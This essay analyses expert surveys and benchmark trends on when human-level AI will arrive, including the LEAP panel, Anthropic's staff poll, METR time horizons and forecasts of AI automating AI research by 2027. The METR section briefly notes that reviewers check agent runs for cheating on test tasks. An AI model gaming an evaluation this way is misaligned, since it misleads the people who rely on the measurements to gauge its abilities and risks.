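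This makes it hard to tell from the survey how far researchers and developers disagree. The researchers' date for HLMI, 2047, is nearly 20 years later than the dates Amodei and Altman gave in early 2025. But changing the question's format moves the researchers' date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69. HLMI also includes physical work, which Amodei's "powerful AI" does not. Even the earliest version of the researchers' date, about 2040, is later than most company leaders' forecasts, so it is fairly safe to conclude that researchers expect later dates than developers do.

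The question's wording makes a smaller difference, in years, to forecasts of an early arrival. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years between the dates they gave a 50% chance.

Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used the same wording in each survey, so any bias in the HLMI question was much the same in 2022 and 2023. The shift towards earlier dates also holds for both question formats used in 2023. The format with the later date put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

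### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023, and 85% of them did not reply. Katja Grace, who leads the project, posted a summary online, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024). A reader objected in the comments that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry that expert surveys in general may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

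A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased, but it gives the people who stayed away a great deal of weight. Suppose the respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the people who did not reply would have said 40%. The true average would be

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%

Nearly all of the ten-point difference would then carry over into the result. So the survey is accurate only if the people who ignored it have roughly the same opinions as the people who took it.

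AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, answers this objection. The survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. AI Impacts offered payment, typically $50, and sent several reminders to encourage people without strong opinions to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit in protest at the content. Around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them had probably not reached the page that mentioned extinction.

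Grace also argues that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey this large. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its results imply a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts conducted its survey well, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the 85% who didn't respond may not share the respondents' views.

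The strongest evidence in the FAQ concerns the risk of extinction. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure. This is a good answer to critics of the extinction results, but Grace does not report the same check for dates. Some people may have ignored the survey because they find the idea of human-level machines silly, and they would probably have given late dates.

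AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate could not have changed the results much. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and in all three surveys they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. On this evidence, a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date, whereas critics who suspect that too many enthusiasts responded would expect a later one.

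There is very little direct evidence about why people decline to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link in its invitation for anyone who wanted to explain why they were declining, and 12 people used it. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI progress. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this motive is, and people who object strongly enough to explain themselves are unlikely to be typical.

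The sample includes company researchers as well as academics, but many people who build the leading models now publish little of their work, so a survey of conference authors can easily miss them.

### The 2024 survey and old opinions

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and received answers from 1,580 researchers. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts announced this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

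These opinions were months old when readers first saw them. At the end of October 2025, at least ten months after the survey, Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 results appeared as a preprint within about three months, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper only in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered. Someone who finds the journal article could easily mistake its 2047 estimate for what researchers thought in 2025.

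The delay matters more for AI than for most subjects. The 2023 respondents answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The 2024 respondents had at most a few months' experience with such models, and none had seen AI agents do a day's programming or prove a famous conjecture. These surveys don't measure how much such results would have changed their answers.

Other forecasts give some idea of how fast opinion moved in the meantime. Grace and colleagues note that the median on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus has different forecasters and a different question, so its eight-year drop does not show how far the 2047 date would have moved. The ESPAI series is no better a guide, because its HLMI date moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and then by 13 years in just over a year.

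### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose annual conference is one of the six venues in the ESPAI, published a survey of 475 AI researchers in March 2025. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of the researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

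The 76% figure contains no date, although the article presents it beside a forecast that had moved to a later year. Sutton, who gives AGI an even chance by 2040, and Russell, whose book suggests something closer to the end of the century, could both have given the majority's answer. Someone who thinks scaling will work might also expect it to take 40 years because of shortages of chips and electricity. Turning the result into a forecast would require knowing how soon the respondents expected new approaches to appear.

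The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. In March 2025, some researchers might have included reasoning models and large teams of agents, while others might have meant only language models trained on more text. If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, researchers using the narrower definition could reasonably say that the prediction about scaling had not failed. That would be harder to argue under the broader definition.

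The survey is better evidence of why developers and researchers disagree than of how much they disagree. Amodei and Legg based their early dates partly on existing trends continuing, but roughly three quarters of the researchers surveyed doubted that such trends would lead to AGI without new ideas. We can't tell from the result how many of these doubters, like Hassabis, expected the new ideas within a few years.

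## What happens when different groups answer the same questions

Company leaders and surveyed researchers have mostly answered different questions, so part of the difference between their predicted dates comes from definitions and wording. It is fairer to compare groups that answered the same question at about the same time, but the few such comparisons so far seem to contradict one another. On a large panel of experts, people from the AI industry made much the same forecasts as computer scientists and economists. But when Anthropic polled its own staff, they expected far more of AI by 2030 than the American public did.

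### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves:

- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, of whom 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
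- 68 economists, of whom 54 were professors
- 119 policy experts, mostly from think tanks and research institutes

Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

LEAP avoids some weaknesses of the conference surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of answers and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave of five or six questions, about three times as long as respondents spent on the whole ESPAI. Most questions also have an answer that somebody can look up later, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars.

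The panel is weakest on industry, the group that matters most here. Of the 1,640 people from industry whom the institute listed as possible recruits, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8.5% of computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy experts. The industry group grew to 76 because some people recruited in other ways turned out to work at companies. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people the institute first set out to reach, but only 8% of those who answered.

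Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving each laboratory employee more weight, which raised their share to 16% and left the main results unchanged. They also gave less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, because they had answered at twice the expected rate. But giving extra weight to the laboratory staff who answered helps only if their views are similar to those of the staff who didn't. The views may differ, because employees who expect AGI in two years and are working long hours to build it may have little time for a monthly survey.

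### How far the expert groups differed

Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts, which came from 14 questions with several dates and probability levels. The four groups form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. In 32 of them, or 7.8%, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the groups held the same views, about 5% of the comparisons, or 20, would reach that level by chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result "raises questions about popular narratives" in which economists doubt AI and company employees are optimistic about it.

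The excess of 32 over 20 doesn't mean much, because the same people answered all the questions, and a person who expects fast progress on one usually expects it on others. A few unusually optimistic people who happened to be in one group could therefore produce many significant differences at once.

A bigger limitation is that none of the 14 questions was about when AGI would arrive. Two were about the overall speed or impact of AI, and others were about more specific topics such as electricity use, investment, drug sales and AI companions. An engineer at OpenAI and a professor could agree on how much electricity AI will use in 2030 and still disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive.

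The groups were also too small to reveal moderate differences, and Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between them have less statistical power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals among its respondents. With groups of that size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

2.8 × √(1/63 + 1/57) ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

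A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. When LEAP asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the middle half of the answers fell between 9% and 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With that much spread, if computer scientists typically said 18% and industry people 26%, a comparison of the two groups would have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the difference.

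For the 20 people at the five leading companies and the 41 computer science professors, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Even if all 61 people answered, the two groups' typical answers would have to be about as far apart as 18% and 30% for a test to detect the difference reliably.

Murphy and colleagues did not make that narrower comparison. They grouped the 20 with 56 other industry people, which would hide much of any difference. Imagine that the 20 expected some milestone 15 years sooner than the professors did, while the other 56 agreed with the professors exactly. The average for the whole industry group would then be only

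15 × 20 ÷ 76 ≈ 4 years

earlier. LEAP is therefore fairly good evidence that the AI industry as a whole doesn't differ enormously from other experts on near-term questions. It is weak evidence about the companies that train the most capable models.

### Disagreement within groups

In a companion survey on AI's economic effects, published in 2026, forecasts similarly varied more within groups than between them. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Among other forecasts, they estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

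That result is compatible with a large gap between the groups' averages. In an invented example, two groups of equal size forecast the arrival of AGI. One group's average is 2037 and the other's is 2045, and individual dates within each group have a standard deviation of 12 years. Each group's average is four years from the overall average, so the share of the total variation that comes from the difference between the groups is

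4² ÷ (4² + 12²) = 16 ÷ 160 = 10%

The other 90% of the variation in forecasts is disagreement within each profession, so a person's profession would be a poor guide to their forecast. An eight-year gap between the two professions would still be large enough to change a government's plans.

Individual LEAP experts disagreed widely in the reasons they wrote down. In 2025 one believed there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". A third thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's launch gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five, while a fourth thought progress over the same period had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems.

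Experts were also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts, including the range each person considered plausible. Disagreement between experts explained 51% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty explained the other 49%. The combined forecast would have remained very uncertain even if all the experts had agreed on their central estimates.

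### Chances and votes

The most widely reported LEAP result came from asking panellists about three scenarios for the speed of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for the moderate one. They used the 23% figure to show how far experts' views were from those of AI company leaders.

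But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The answers are forecasts of how that vote will divide, not the probability that a given scenario will win it.

Two invented panellists, Carla and Dev, show why. Carla is certain that the moderate scenario will be the best match, but she expects 20% of her colleagues to choose the rapid one. Dev thinks there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that every panellist will choose rapid, and an 80% chance that none will, so the share he expects is also 20%. Both might therefore write 20%, although Carla thinks rapid progress won't happen and Dev thinks it has a 20% chance.

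Critics pointed this out soon after publication, and the blogger titotal wrote a full account of the mistake. The institute accepted the criticism and, by early December 2025, had reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its launch announcement, as acknowledged in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

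The institute asked the question this way because it rewards accuracy and needs an outcome against which to score each forecast. Nobody can measure which of three long descriptions the world most resembles the way someone with the data can count driverless taxi rides. The panel's later vote provides an outcome, but it makes the answers harder to interpret.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario is not very slow. In it, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours by 2030, and can book a week's family holiday. Some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. The November report nevertheless described this as progress that "will plateau at close-to-current levels". Someone who expected a real plateau could do no better than predict votes for the slow scenario. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" was meant to include outcomes outside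 the range of the descriptions, and agreed to make this clearer.

Every expert group answered the same question, so the correction matters less for comparing them with each other than for comparing them with company leaders. But asking people to predict a vote may make the groups look more alike than they are. An optimist at an AI company and a sceptical professor are forecasting the same panel's vote, and each has to allow for colleagues who disagree. Both will tend to answer closer to the middle than their own view of AI would suggest.

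Some evidence of a gap with company leaders remains after the correction. The median expert expected white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030. That is below the 6.8% implied by recent trends, but far from Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The jobs question does not depend on anyone's vote, though it measures AI's effect on the economy rather than what AI can do.

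### The waves of 2026

LEAP first published a forecast of AGI's arrival in its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as an affordable system on the market that beats strong professionals at desk work. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The median member of each group gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century.

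This question is also about the panel's opinion, and its wording probably makes the dates later. Most of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could take time after the first system qualifies. Brockman believed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but if he had been on the panel, he could still have given a later year because he would have had to wait for sceptics to agree. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also gives a harder test, in which the system has to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who used that standard would have had reason to forecast a later date.

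The summary gives one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether industry experts chose earlier years than professors. When experts and superforecasters differed in the first three waves, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did.

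The institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Superforecasters then gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while a small group of experts gave about a 45% chance. In 2026 the superforecasters' answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (80% × 50%). The figures are only roughly comparable because the forecasters and the test for AGI were different, but the gap between superforecasters and experts has almost disappeared.

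LEAP also asked experts about the impact of AI by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by how much they change society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average expert gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. The combined chance is 35%, up from 32% in 2025. Level 9 is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so this combined figure is the nearest LEAP has come to forecasting it.

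That 35% looks high beside the AGI forecast, since the experts' median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference is that the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. But it also makes sense for the 35% to be higher if AI can transform society before it can do every desk job, or before most of the panel agrees that it can.

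The two expert groups' answers were much closer to each other than to the public's. The table also includes an answer from the ninth wave about harm caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers that wave.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
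| Longest software task AI will do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the possible benefits of AI and included no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask experts what would follow if AI progressed rapidly and, by 2030, matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert still expected economic growth in advanced economies of only 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the explosive growth that some people expect from such AI. The median estimate of the chance of growth of 10% or more was one in ten.

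### Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has published the largest comparison involving people inside a leading AI company. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

The gap was just as striking for people's own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs. On average, staff thought AI could handle the work that takes up 75% of their time, compared with 28% for other workers, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed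 mainly about how fast it would improve.

Anthropic collected 1,334 responses in an internal poll covering every department, so the respondents were not all researchers or engineers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online and weighted their answers to match the American population. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030. The adults could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these people out of the percentages. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

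Public expectations also rose quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in the second half of September, 44% expected AI to be able to make such a discovery by 2030. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and published its Navier–Stokes proof earlier that month, which may explain the rise.

The figures of 91% and 39% are the shares of people who expected the ability by 2030, not the probabilities they assigned to it. Someone who thought it barely more likely than not counts the same as someone who was certain, so a modest difference in belief can produce a much larger difference in the shares. For instance, if individual probabilities in each group had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, averages of about 63% for staff and 47% for adults would produce the published shares. A 16-point difference in average probability would then appear as a 52-point difference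 in the shares. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages would be about 77% and 44%.

Sacher and colleagues also used Anthropic's own economic model to convert each person's answers into a forecast of American economic growth in 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for adults. The model calculates growth from a person's beliefs about AI's abilities, adoption and autonomy, how much time it saves, and how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, so respondents did not have to predict growth themselves.

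The results therefore depend on the model as well as on who answers the questions. Even the ordinary adults' answers implied faster growth in 2030 than LEAP's median expert expected in 2050 under rapid AI progress. The forecasts also cover different countries, since LEAP asked about all advanced economies, but that can't explain much of a 20-year gap. Many of LEAP's experts evidently think AI's abilities will turn into growth more slowly than Anthropic's model assumes.

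Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between the two growth figures. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of other adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but don't seem to have different theories of how the labour market works.

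### Reconciling the results

The LEAP and Anthropic results can both be right because they compare different people. Anthropic's staff work at one of the companies training the most capable models. Only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group worked at one of the five leading companies, and some of those worked at Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. So LEAP could report no clear difference between industry and academia even if Anthropic's staff held very unusual views.

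Anthropic's survey also had no separate group of academic researchers, so it can't show how far staff disagree with professors. LEAP's experts expected faster progress than the public in 71% of the forecasts where Murphy and colleagues could tell which answer meant more progress. If professors are like the rest of those experts, they probably disagree with Anthropic's staff less than the public does.

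In one exception, in 2025, the average member of the public expected 26% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario, while the average expert expected 23%. Academics might therefore be no closer than the public to Anthropic's staff on a question about very advanced AI, such as one about a Nobel-level discovery. Nobody has asked academics and Anthropic's staff the same question, so the size of the gap between them is a guess.

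LEAP's industry respondents and Anthropic's staff should not stand in for company leaders either. AI that can do anything a person can do remotely, like Amodei's "country of geniuses", should be able to do at least 80% of most desk jobs. Yet in August 2026 a large minority of Anthropic's staff did not expect AI to be able to do that much of their own work by 2030. This fits Amodei's February 2026 forecast, which gave roughly even odds of arrival by early 2029. It fits much less well with what Anthropic told the White House in March 2025, that it expected powerful AI by early 2027.

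## What measured progress implies about dates

Forecasters can also measure how quickly AI is improving and project the trend forward, so the date doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The best-known trend comes from METR, which tests AI models on tasks that people have been timed doing. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models, and a prominent group of forecasters used that estimate to predict that AI will take over AI research in 2027. These forecasts still require judgement about what to measure, how long the trend will last and what level of ability matters.

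### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve to each model's results. The curve starts near certain success on very short tasks and falls towards certain failure on very long ones. It can take this form:

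chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and *b* is 1, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to an employer who cannot check the work.

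A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new test with much longer tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

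The two horizons allow a rough check on that rate. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, and the measurements were 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months. The two rates don't have to match exactly, because METR changed the tasks between measurements.

### From a time horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays the same, the wait for any longer horizon is

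time = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

A full-time working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the present 27 hours. Models would need 2.63 doublings to reach it, which would take about 9.5 months at the current pace. It would take about 18 months at the pace METR found for 2019 to early 2025, which was one doubling every seven months.

| Task length for a person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
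|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Even at the slower pace, models would by 2032 have a 50% chance of completing a ten-year software project. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has to argue either that the trend will not continue or that it measures the wrong thing.

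Errors in the present horizon have a fairly small effect on the dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the analysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

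The choice of tasks and starting date makes more difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the tasks, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between those two, so it is no evidence that the pace has increased since January.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes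 in 2023, so some of the growth over the next two years was in the easier range. The growth since early 2025 has all been in the harder range and has been at least as fast.

There is also an argument that the trend should speed up. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, because they know how to divide the work, notice mistakes and recover from them. If AI learns these skills, the horizon could rise sharply without any large improvement in the model. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a curve with such a sharp rise. But those models had horizons of an hour or less, and these skills matter least on tasks that short.

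### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

For its other measurement, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

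METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's figures are based on scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely these track general ability.

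Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still argue from public models alone that the pace jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise did not change. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are added.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause, though other factors probably helped in late 2025. AI still can't by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

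Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are also missing, so the public has a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from benchmarks and has to trust METR on the rest. METR deserves considerable trust because it took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions. But even the people who saw the redacted evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

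Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The company told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

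### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source supplied half of past progress, and only the methods have accelerated. Progress in methods must then triple for the total to double:

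0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and estimates a range of roughly four to nine times. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, which brings Cotra's final guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

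The agreement between these two figures depends on the assumption that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work. If their work mattered less than computing power, with a weight of 30% rather than 50%, tripling the rate of discovery would take 39 times as much work. Nobody at Anthropic reports an increase close to that. So either researchers' work matters about as much as Cotra assumes, or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

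### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors later moved their own dates back, and Voss reported in 2026 that one of them, Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast for AGI to 2034. By August he had moved his date earlier, and he gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, sooner than any of his colleagues expected. The group says this milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

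Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected superhuman AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which they think would let it automate all white-collar work.

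Their main input is METR's estimate of the acceleration, reduced to the part that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI part is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

The model quantifies the feedback loop that Amodei and others expect, in which AI speeds up its own development. As AI improves, it does more of the coding and chooses better experiments to run, an ability the group calls research taste. The group ran the model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. It also tried several simpler methods that project a single trend.

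| Method | Date for superhuman AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Projecting research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Projecting the gain in software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Projecting the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projecting staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
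| The full feedback model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

These methods agree partly because they draw on the same evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data from the past year or so, and if that period was unusual, most of the dates will be wrong.

The February 2027 date deserves the least confidence. If a forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, the model may be badly wrong. Discarding the runs in which it didn't happen doesn't fix the model, because the remaining runs use the same equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its dates moved later.

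Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies this feedback loop, accepts the shorter timelines but is less sure about the explosion that might follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work adds up to more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The past year provided strong evidence for the first step but weaker evidence for the other two, and the loop accelerates on its own only if all three together are strong enough. Davidson thinks it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

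The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a program can usually mark the result. Companies train models by rewarding answers that pass such checks, so one would expect the fastest progress on these tasks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found the same pattern in its own data. Three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, showed that progress had accelerated. A fourth, which tests models without tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be conclusive.

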